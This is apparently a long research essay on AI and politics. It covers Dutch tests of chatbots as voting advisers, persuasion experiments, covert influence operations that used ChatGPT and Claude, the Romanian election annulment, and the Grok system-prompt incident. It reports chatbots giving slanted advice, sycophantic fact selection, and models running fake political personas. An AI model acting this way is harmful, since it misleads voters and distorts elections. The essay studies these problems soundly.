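Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as voting advisers. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). It also compared the chatbots with two established online tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match people's answers to policy questions with the parties' positions.

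Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

A good adviser would have produced a very different result. Coverage of the test names 11 parties. If each had the same number of profiles, an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would put any two parties together in first place in at most 2/11 (18%) of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended some parties, such as the Christian Democratic Appeal, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly.

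This seems to have been unintended. The authority stressed that the chatbots were not deliberately biased, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models predict likely text, so a prominent party on the user's side of politics can seem like a safe choice. His explanation fits the two parties the chatbots suggested most, which were also expected to take the most seats. It fits less well with JA21, a young right-wing party that came up surprisingly often despite comparatively little media coverage.

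The problem extends beyond one election. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the Dutch regulator found that fewer than 1% of the chatbots' recommendations mentioned a specific local party (NL Times, *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*). In Denmark, researchers found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

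These tests measured the chatbots' advice, which may not have changed how people voted. D66, which the Dutch chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the 2025 election. That result does not prove the advice was harmless, since nobody knows how D66 would have done if no voter had asked a chatbot.

A rough estimate of the effect is the product of three shares: the share of voters who ask a chatbot, the share of those whose vote is changed by its advice, and the share of that advice that points to the wrong party. If these were 10%, 10% and 50%, chatbots would redirect 0.5% of all votes to the wrong party. That is enough to decide a close race, and could have done so in 2025. Friends and relatives give bad advice too, but their mistakes point in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas several chatbots can share errors that favour the same parties.

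Chatbots can also help voters. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using his team's chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. He still thinks people should ask chatbots about the parties rather than for a recommendation. In Germany, the developers of Wahl.Chat based their chatbot on party manifestos and designed it to tell users when a party had not addressed a question.

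### Slant and sycophancy

Biased advice does not necessarily divide people. Suppose two residents of the town rate the hostel for asylum seekers on a scale from 0, for strong support, to 100, for strong opposition. One starts at 40 and the other at 60. A few months of chatbot use could change their views in different ways:

| Effect of the chatbot | Supporter | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 20 |
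| Moves both towards opposition | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Moves only the opponent | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Moves each towards their own side | 35 | 65 | 30 |

A consistent slant that moves everyone equally may be unfair and may swing an election, but it doesn't push people further apart. If only some people are open to the message, the gap can widen. Something like this may have happened in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, where Republicans and independents accounted for most of the conservative shift while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

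The Dutch advice resembles the bottom row. The authority found that the chatbots underrepresented the political centre. They would often advise a voter slightly left of centre to choose the large left-wing party, and a voter slightly right of centre to choose the PVV. If both followed the advice, two people with similar opinions would vote for parties that are far apart.

Sycophancy could have the same effect on opinions. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people give better ratings to answers that match their own views, the training rewards agreement. This can happen even if the developer only wants answers that people like and has no view about a political issue such as asylum seekers.

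Suppose the opponent asks a chatbot whether the hostel has made the town less safe, and it gives him three accurate facts about local crime. The supporter asks whether people are blaming the hostel unfairly, and it gives her three accurate facts about false rumours. Both become more confident in their views. A fact-checker would find no errors in either answer, because the bias lies in which facts the chatbot selected for each person. In a public feed the residents might at least come across each other's evidence, but here neither knows what the other was told.

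Developers can try to reduce such agreement through design. In the conspiracy theory experiment that Bengio and colleagues review, an AI system reduced people's belief by disagreeing with them and offering evidence. A chatbot could also give both residents the same summary however they phrased the question, although some users may find that chatbot less pleasant and switch to a competitor.

Whether chatbots that agree with their users increase political division needs a separate test. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to an agreeable chatbot or one that gives everybody the same answer, let them use it as they normally would, and question them some weeks later. They would need to ask people how they feel about their opponents as well as how confident they are in their views. A person can become surer of her view on the hostel without liking her opponents any less, just as Gauthier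 and colleagues' participants changed their opinions without changing their feelings about the parties.

### From colder feelings to unrest

These experiments measured what individuals saw, felt, believed or received as advice. None measured riots, which are far removed from a two-degree fall on a feeling thermometer, and none could show whether a court or an election authority had become weaker.

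Averages are a poor guide to unrest because few people take part in it, so even effects this small could matter. Suppose hostility in a town of 50,000 people follows a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations above the average would join a violent crowd. That is about 67 people. If everyone's hostility rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number would be about 93, an increase of almost 40%. A change that would be hard to detect in a survey could then produce a noticeably larger crowd.

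The calculation assumes that the most hostile people's feelings shift as much as everyone else's. Their feelings might not shift at all, because they already hate the hostel and get their news from a private group chat. The number willing to join would then stay at 67 even if the average rose. A feed might also help them find one another without changing their feelings, by showing them all the same post about a meeting place and time, and a feeling thermometer would not detect that.

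The stability of institutions is even further from what the experiments measured. Trust in an election may collapse because the losing candidate rejects the result and his supporters believe him, even if they had never disliked their opponents. A country's courts may keep working while its voters detest one another. Hostile feelings can make institutional breakdown more likely, but how much depends on politicians, police, journalists and judges, and no experiment on individual feeds has varied their behavior.

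Investigators of the 2024 British riots could count how many people had seen the false name given for the attacker, but they had no way to test how many rioters would have stayed at home if feeds had ranked posts differently.

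## How much has deliberate misuse of AI affected politics?

The evidence on deliberate misuse also leaves a gap between what people saw and what they did in response. Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions, and AI companies regularly catch customers using chatbots for covert propaganda. There is much less evidence that these operations reached many people, and even less that any of them changed an election result.

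### Persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a text conversation in which the model argued for it. The effect was the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. Two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

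The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models personal information added less than one point, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter.

Training made more difference. The researchers took a small model whose weights anyone can download and built a second system to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind. The small model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second system picked the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without opening an account with a leading AI company.

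Other researchers tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 presidential election. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The shifts were around ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

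Most people who move from 10 to 14 on such a scale will still vote as they planned, so a shift of four points does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides. The participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

### Chatbots against professionals

A political party can already hire people to persuade voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

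| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at a debater's pace and length, about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it produced almost 300 words in under a second. This suggests that its advantage came mainly from how much it could write.

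In a separate experiment, people chatted with either an AI or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. This is one of the few results about what people do, although giving a few pence is very different from voting.

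Most of the change in opinion fades. One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third remained among Lin and colleagues' American voters some weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their 2026 participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

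### Does the AI have to lie?

An AI can persuade without lying, but more persuasive models tend to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when they told another model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people changed their minds.

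Listeners were poor at noticing those errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. A propagandist could therefore persuade about as well without making false claims, and a rule against them would leave most of AI's persuasive power intact.

A campaign can also spread falsehoods unintentionally. Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In a commentary on the experiments, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) found this imbalance uncomfortable. The same conversation in such a campaign belongs in two categories, because the persuasion is deliberate but the falsehoods are a malfunction.

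### Whose capability is it?

None of these experiments involved misuse. The researchers had permission to run them, and the models mostly defended ordinary policies. The experiments' results show what the models can do, regardless of who runs them or why.

The experiments apply most directly to deliberate persuasion, because the models had instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. They also cite research in which ordinary chatbot conversations shifted people's political views, though the size of a deliberate effect doesn't reliably indicate the size of an accidental one.

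### What AI companies have caught

Evidence of actual misuse comes largely from companies that examine their own customers' accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes invented American and Chinese immigrant characters who encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to social media accounts automatically and manage their interactions. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

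Some operations try to silence people. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) summarises a case in which Chinese operators ran thousands of fake social media accounts and used them to report dissidents to the platforms. If a platform believes enough false complaints, it may suspend a dissident's account, which stops her followers from reading her posts without changing anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also includes cases of surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Persuasion experiments don't measure this kind of harm, and neither do counts of how many people saw a piece of propaganda.

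The available evidence mostly suggests that AI-generated propaganda has had limited reach. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' investigations have found little evidence that people shared it widely. They add that AI-generated items make up only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading. That figure depends on people flagging the items and then recognising that AI produced them, and AI-generated text is difficult to identify.

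### The Connolly video

A fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. People reported it, and the platform removed it for breaking its rules, according to the World Internet Conference. Its account does not include an estimate of how many people saw the video. Connolly won the election.

Her victory shows that the video did not decide the result. It could still have persuaded some of her supporters to stay at home, and in a closer race that might have mattered. Unlike the arguments in the experiments, a false report of withdrawal leaves a voter's opinion of the candidate unchanged but convinces him that voting for her is pointless. Voters need to believe it only until the polls close, so it matters little here that persuasion fades over several months. But the candidate can easily disprove it by appearing in public and announcing that she is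 still in the race.

### Is cheap content enough?

People can accept every result from the persuasion experiments and still doubt that AI-made disinformation has much effect. These skeptics argue that false content was already plentiful, and that propagandists have more trouble finding an audience than finding something to say. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for expecting less effect outside the laboratory: distributing content often costs more than making it, people have more to lose by changing their beliefs, and they hear competing views.

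They also review an experiment that supports this argument, in which 8,221 participants read either real covert propaganda or propaganda written by AI. The AI-written text raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, and the human-written text raised it by 23. This suggests that AI would make propaganda cheaper to produce but not more convincing.

Using AI to write false articles may save an operator little. Suppose he pays £100 for an article and £1,000 for advertising that puts it in front of 10,000 readers. If AI writes the article for free, his total cost falls by 9%, from £1,100 to £1,000.

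The main reply is that conversation has different costs, because a human persuader can talk to only a few people at once. The policy conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. At £12 an hour, the basic rate for the lowest-paid human persuaders, 10,000 such conversations would cost £28,000. If an AI conversation costs five pence, an invented figure, the same number would cost £500.

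These figures exclude the cost of an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid the listeners about £12 an hour. An operator who had to buy attention at that rate would spend another £28,000, so replacing the human persuaders would cut the total from £56,000 to £28,500, or roughly in half. A company whose chatbot people already consult about politics would avoid the audience cost and pay only the remaining £500. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign has access to the best models, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for.

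Autonomous accounts can also get attention with few resources, because they can befriend people before trying to persuade them. In a 2025 case, operators used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run more than 100 political characters on social media, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*. A structured record tracked each character's activity and changing political views to keep the character consistent across platforms and languages. Anthropic's researchers considered this slow approach harder to detect than an attempt to go viral, and potentially more effective. Testing whether it is more effective would require measuring the opinions of people who did not know they were talking to a machine, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ethical concerns make realistic studies of manipulation difficult.

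Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not help much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, almost 95% of participants who saw an AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded them. Perceived political bias may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Exposing who is behind an operation might therefore weaken it more than revealing that it uses AI.

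The sceptics have the stronger argument about articles and posts. Their case is weaker for conversations, where AI is clearly more persuasive than the people it would replace. However, an operator still has to find people willing to talk to it.

### Reach and persuasiveness

The number of people an AI talks to can matter more than how persuasive it is. The table combines the effects measured in 2026 with invented audiences, and the slant in its last row is also invented.

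| | Share of voters reached | Average shift among them | Average shift among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert chatbot, months before the election | 1% | 1.9 points | 0.02 points |
| Covert chatbot, just before the election | 1% | 12.9 points | 0.13 points |
| Popular chatbot with a slight, unintended slant | 30% | 1 point | 0.30 points |

In this example, the slight slant moves average opinion more than twice as far as the covert operation does at its best. The covert operation would have the larger effect if its operator reached 5% of voters just before the election. The operator could also do more damage with a small audience by concentrating on a district where a few hundred votes decide the result. Filling in the table for a real election would require knowing how many people had political conversations with each kind of chatbot.

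### What a count of operations measures

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. This total includes scams and cyberattacks as well as political operations, so it is not a count of political misuse alone.

Even a count limited to political operations would depend on how hard the company looked for them. Suppose 200 covert operations use a company's chatbot in one year and its investigators catch 10% of them, or 20. The next year there are 150 operations, but a larger team catches 20%, or 30. The company would report 50% more operations even though the actual number fell by 25%.

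Published cases of AI misuse are subject to detection bias, which arises when the chance of recording something depends on who is looking and how. Investigators find more of what resembles earlier cases, and they choose which ones to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, rather than typical misuse. Operators also use tools from more than one company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, aimed at Africa and Britain, that also tried to make videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI had exposed the same operation a year earlier, so adding up the reports could count it twice. If the operators had switched to a model on their own computers, no AI company would have had their conversations to examine.

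The reports miss some cases, so misuse could be more common than they suggest. But more operations would not necessarily mean a larger effect, because a network whose posts nobody reads counts the same as one that reaches a million voters.

The counts are least useful for comparing misuse with harm from ordinary use. Misuse investigators look for deceptive customers, so they are not looking for cases where a customer asks an honest question and receives a slanted answer. If a company reports 30 covert operations and no cases of harm from ordinary use, the reason may only be that nobody was assigned to look for such harm. The Dutch data protection authority found lopsided voting advice by testing chatbots with the profiles of typical voters, which a search for suspicious accounts would not have included.

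A company could reduce the bias by also examining a random sample of political conversations and recording how often the answers were false or favoured one side, regardless of who asked. This would produce comparable figures for covert operators and ordinary users. Covert operations might be too rare to appear in the sample, so the company would still need investigators to search for them. It would also have to follow what the operators posted elsewhere, because their conversations with a chatbot do not show how many people later read the result.

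## How should a case be classified when attackers exploit a system that works as designed?

Counting covert operations and slanted answers separately only works if each case belongs to one group. In several well-known political cases, people set out to deceive or to stir up hatred, and a feed that was working normally may have spread their posts much further. Version A of the rumour was similar, because the operator's success also depended on the ranking rule.

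### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Facebook users, including people linked to the army, had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya for years. In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages that almost 12 million people followed, and banned the army's commander-in-chief. Two months later it removed pages that seemed to be about beauty or entertainment but had hidden links to the army.

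Few people dispute these facts, but investigators have described Facebook's part in them differently. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) treated Facebook mainly as an instrument that people used to spread hate, in a country where most users saw it as the whole internet. The mission also criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further. It argued, partly from internal documents disclosed by a former Facebook employee, that the company's engagement-based ranking actively promoted anti-Rohingya posts, and that the company knew or should have known this.

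According to the UN mission, Facebook should have removed hateful posts faster and employed more people who could read Burmese. Amnesty's explanation implies that this would have been too little, because Facebook's ranking would have kept promoting the hateful posts that moderators missed. The two explanations are compatible, because the posts came from both the army's accounts and ordinary users, and the ranking could have spread both.

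Neither investigation could establish how much of the violence would have happened without the feed. The UN mission called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence and discrimination. Soldiers carried out much of the killing, and an army can order killings without a social media campaign. But years of hateful posts might have made civilians more willing to join in, or less willing to object.

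### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, officials disagree even about whether an attack took place before the vote. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Polls at the start of that month had put him below 1%, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024).

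Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified several intelligence notes, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election. Dobrescu (2025) summarises the court's reasons in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The court found that Georgescu had received preferential treatment on the platforms, that his campaign had misused their algorithms, that its material lacked the labels the law requires, and that he had reported spending nothing.

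The court's reasons for the annulment included both misuse of algorithms and preferential treatment, which are different accusations. If outsiders tricked TikTok's recommender, which chooses the videos each user sees, the company was partly their victim. But Georgescu could have benefited without any trick if TikTok's own rules favoured him.

The Romanian Intelligence Service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Supporters got instructions from a Telegram channel on which hashtags and emojis to use, and on how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. The service also reported that TikTok had classed political posts from this network as entertainment and shown them widely, but had heavily filtered other candidates' posts.

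But the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, declassified at the same time, states that analysts had found no artificial amplification campaign on TikTok up to election day. It says the sudden surge in views, which reached hundreds of millions, came after 25 November. Curiosity about a surprise winner could explain much of that surge, which came after the vote and so could not have affected it.

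Many of the accounts also belonged to genuine supporters. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used the hashtag #CG11. It had identified 76 that were created only to promote Georgescu, and at least 80% belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily. Organising volunteers on Telegram is ordinary campaigning in most democracies, although teaching them to get round TikTok's checks is more questionable.

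The investigative outlet VSquare reports that in December 2024 TikTok removed three covert networks of fake accounts, one of which supported Georgescu and a far-right party, AUR. That network had 27,217 accounts but only 70,800 followers in total, on average fewer than three per account. Accounts with so few followers can hardly reach the public directly, but they could have made Georgescu look popular by commenting on other people's videos, or given the recommender false signs of interest. How well this worked is unknown.

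*Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), from the Polish research centre OSW, describes the ruling as procedurally doubtful and based on vague evidence. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out general standards in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) without judging the facts of the case. It advised courts to annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances, because voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. It also advised that such a decision should specify the violations and the evidence, and should not rest solely on classified intelligence.

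Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his case inadmissible in early 2025. The court held that the European Convention's right to free elections applies to elections for a legislature, and that Romania's president is not part of one. It therefore did not rule on whether the evidence justified the annulment.

### Who paid?

Part of the campaign relied on influencers who mostly did not know whom they were helping. According to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs, about 130 TikTok accounts posted videos describing an ideal president, under a hashtag that translates as "balance and verticality". The influencers received about 400 lei for every 20,000 followers through an online marketplace. The videos named no candidate, but many of the comments named Georgescu, and some of these seemed to come from fake accounts.

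The money may have come from one of Georgescu's opponents, the governing National Liberal Party. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, relays a report by the Romanian outlet Snoop.ro that the party had paid for the videos through an agency, Kensington Communication. According to IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, the campaign was meant to encourage votes for pro-Western candidates and received 2.4 million views.

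In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency, Kensington, says it chose a different hashtag and that someone changed it on the marketplace without its involvement. If that is true, an unknown person may have hijacked a legal campaign. Or the change may have been innocent, and Georgescu's supporters may have noticed a popular hashtag. If someone in PNL wanted to raise his profile, perhaps to take votes from another rival, the scheme was deliberate from the start. The influencers would have made the same videos in all three cases.

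A separate set of payments came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the TikTok account "bogpr". In October 2026 prosecutors indicted him for bribing voters, and he is free while he awaits trial. According to Marica's *Romanian prosecutors indict alleged financier of Călin Georgescu's TikTok campaign*, they accuse him of giving away $290,225 in virtual gifts and cryptocurrency between 13 October and 27 November 2024. TikTok had earlier confirmed that he paid $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu. The prosecutors' figure is lower even though it covers a slightly longer period, presumably because they counted only the payments they could link to voters.

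Adevărul's *Vreau să câștige țara* gives a third total from the indictment, almost $958,000 to 265 people over about ten months. Peșchir maintains that his gifts did not depend on how anyone voted. Even if a court convicts him, the crime would be bribery, which does not require misusing a recommender. The popularity of the livestreams he paid for could still have influenced what TikTok recommended.

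The evidence on Russia is also incomplete. The ministry noted close similarities with an earlier Russian campaign that used small influencers in Ukraine, but similar methods do not identify the organiser. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) documents undisclosed payments to influencers, but its researchers deliberately did not assess Russian involvement. 24 Chasa's *Пращат на съд румънския бизнесмен, финансирал кампанията на Джорджеску в Tik Tok* reports that Moscow rejects the accusation.

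### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce certain risks to society. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited "serious indications" of foreign interference.

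In October 2026, almost two years later, the Commission was still investigating. According to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, it is examining coordinated manipulation, automated accounts, political advertising, the risks of the recommender itself, and whether TikTok took account of Romania's language and circumstances. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that evidence from other European elections now contributes to the case.

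Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* that Regnier also wanted to be sure no technology executive had intervened in the election because of personal preferences. The Commission can investigate outsiders, a badly designed recommender and the company's own management in one case without first choosing a category, because the law requires TikTok to manage the risk whatever its source.

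The Commission has gone further in separate proceedings against the same feed that involve no attacker. On 6 November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed can draw people into endless videos about sadness or body image and harm their mental health, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026). TikTok disputes this and can still respond before any decision. The Commission suggested, among other changes, that the feed stop using viewing time to choose videos. This might also make the feed harder to manipulate, since fake accounts can raise a video's viewing time by leaving it running, but manipulators could switch to whatever signal replaced it.

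### Grok and "white genocide"

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false. The users had not misused the chatbot, and no outsider seems to have tricked it.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The false answers and the change to the prompt are established, but only xAI's word supports the claim that nobody in charge had approved it.

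The right category depends on that claim. If an employee acted alone to spread a political message, this was misuse by an insider. If a manager approved the change, it was company policy, and DeepMind's definition of misuse would exclude it because the developer intended the result. If the employee only meant to change answers about South Africa and wrote the instruction badly, the irrelevant answers were a malfunction. For users, it was a malfunction in every case, because they had asked about something else. The language model itself may have worked as designed by following its instructions.

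### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

One way to settle such cases would be to work out which cause contributed more and file the case there. This fails when the causes work together. Suppose an attacker plants a false post, and researchers somehow know how many views it would have received in four situations:

| | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the attacker** | 1,000 | 10,000 |
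| **With the attacker** | 5,000 | 100,000 |

In the top row, an honest user posts the same claim by mistake. The attacker alone multiplies its views by five and amplification alone multiplies them by ten, but together they multiply them by 100. This could happen if the attacker's fake accounts like the post, the ranking model treats the likes as a sign of interest, and real people who then see the post add their own likes.

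Removing the attacker would cut the views from 100,000 to 10,000, a fall of 90%. Removing amplification instead would cut them to 5,000, a fall of 95%. These percentages cannot be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 185%.

The total is too high because it counts many views twice. Of the 100,000 views, 1,000 would have happened anyway. The attacker alone adds 4,000 and amplification alone adds 9,000. The remaining 86,000 happen only when both are present, so removing either one prevents all 86,000.

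Epidemiologists faced this problem long ago. In *Causes* (1976), Kenneth Rothman described each case of a disease as the result of a complete set of conditions, which he called component causes. If any component is missing, that case does not occur. Phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, is a standard example. People with it cannot properly process a substance in most protein, and that substance damages their brains unless they follow a special diet. The damage requires both the gene and an ordinary diet, so one can truthfully call it 100% genetic and 100% dietary.

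The Grok incident had at least three component causes: someone changed the prompt, no review stopped the change, and the model followed the new prompt. If any one of these had been absent, the false answers would not have appeared, so each cause accounts for 100% of the false answers.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. The attacker adds 4,000 views if he comes first and 90,000 if he comes second, an average of 47,000. Amplification adds 9,000 if it comes first and 95,000 if it comes second, an average of 52,000. The two averages add up to the 99,000 extra views. But the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total fairly and does not predict what a remedy would achieve, since police who stopped the attacker would prevent 90,000 views rather than 47,000.

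The value of a remedy also depends on which others are already in place. Once the platform has removed amplification, stopping the attacker prevents only another 4,000 views. A government that paid for both measures based on their separate results, 90% and 95%, would get less from the second than it expected.

These figures don't measure blame. Removing amplification prevents slightly more views, even though the attacker wanted people to believe a lie and the platform's engineers may have taken every reasonable precaution. In real cases, investigators usually observe only the bottom right-hand cell of the table. To estimate the other cells for Romania, TikTok would have to rerun its recommender without the suspicious accounts, and even that would not show how millions of people would have reacted.

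### Several labels or several dimensions

The simplest alternative is to allow a case more than one label. Myanmar would count as both misuse and harm from ordinary use. Grok would count as a malfunction and, if xAI's account is right, probably also as misuse by an insider. Romania would count as alleged misuse and possible harm from ordinary use. Researchers could then find a case by searching for any of its labels.

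Statistics need care when a case can have more than one label. If a database of 100 cases labels 60 as misuse and 70 as ordinary use, 30 must have both labels, and the percentages add up to 130%. The labels also don't show how the causes are related. A case in which an attacker exploited a feed would get the same labels as one in which a fake video and an unrelated ranking problem happened to affect the same election.

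*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions instead:

- Intent: whether anyone intended the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI did harm by succeeding at something or by failing.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both.
- Polarity: whether one agent or several are involved.
- Linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback.
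- Reach: whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

The paper applies these to six catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and conflict between states, and does not cover elections. For Romania, several answers are fairly clear. The case involved both people and AI, with many agents, and viewers' reactions fed back into what TikTok recommended. The harm also reached people who never used the app. Any loss of trust after the annulment was a second-order effect, because it came from the response to the campaign.

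Intent is the hardest dimension to fill in. The paper codes it as intentional, unintentional or "variable", and coding the Romanian case as "variable" would hide the actors' different aims. An unknown client may have wanted to deceive voters, the influencers wanted a fee, the volunteers wanted their candidate to win, and TikTok wanted people to keep watching. A separate entry for each actor, as in the earlier table of states of mind, would record these aims.

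### A causal pathway for Romania

The paper's other method is to draw the path from a hazard (a possible source of harm) through an event to its consequences. Someone could intervene at each step. This method suits the Romanian case better than a label because it can separate the known steps from the alleged ones.

| Step | State of the evidence | Who could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pays about 130 influencers to describe an ideal president | Videos documented, payer disputed | The marketplace, by checking its client; the influencers, by labelling the videos |
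| Comments under the videos name Georgescu | Reported by the ministry, with signs of fake accounts | TikTok, by detecting the fake accounts |
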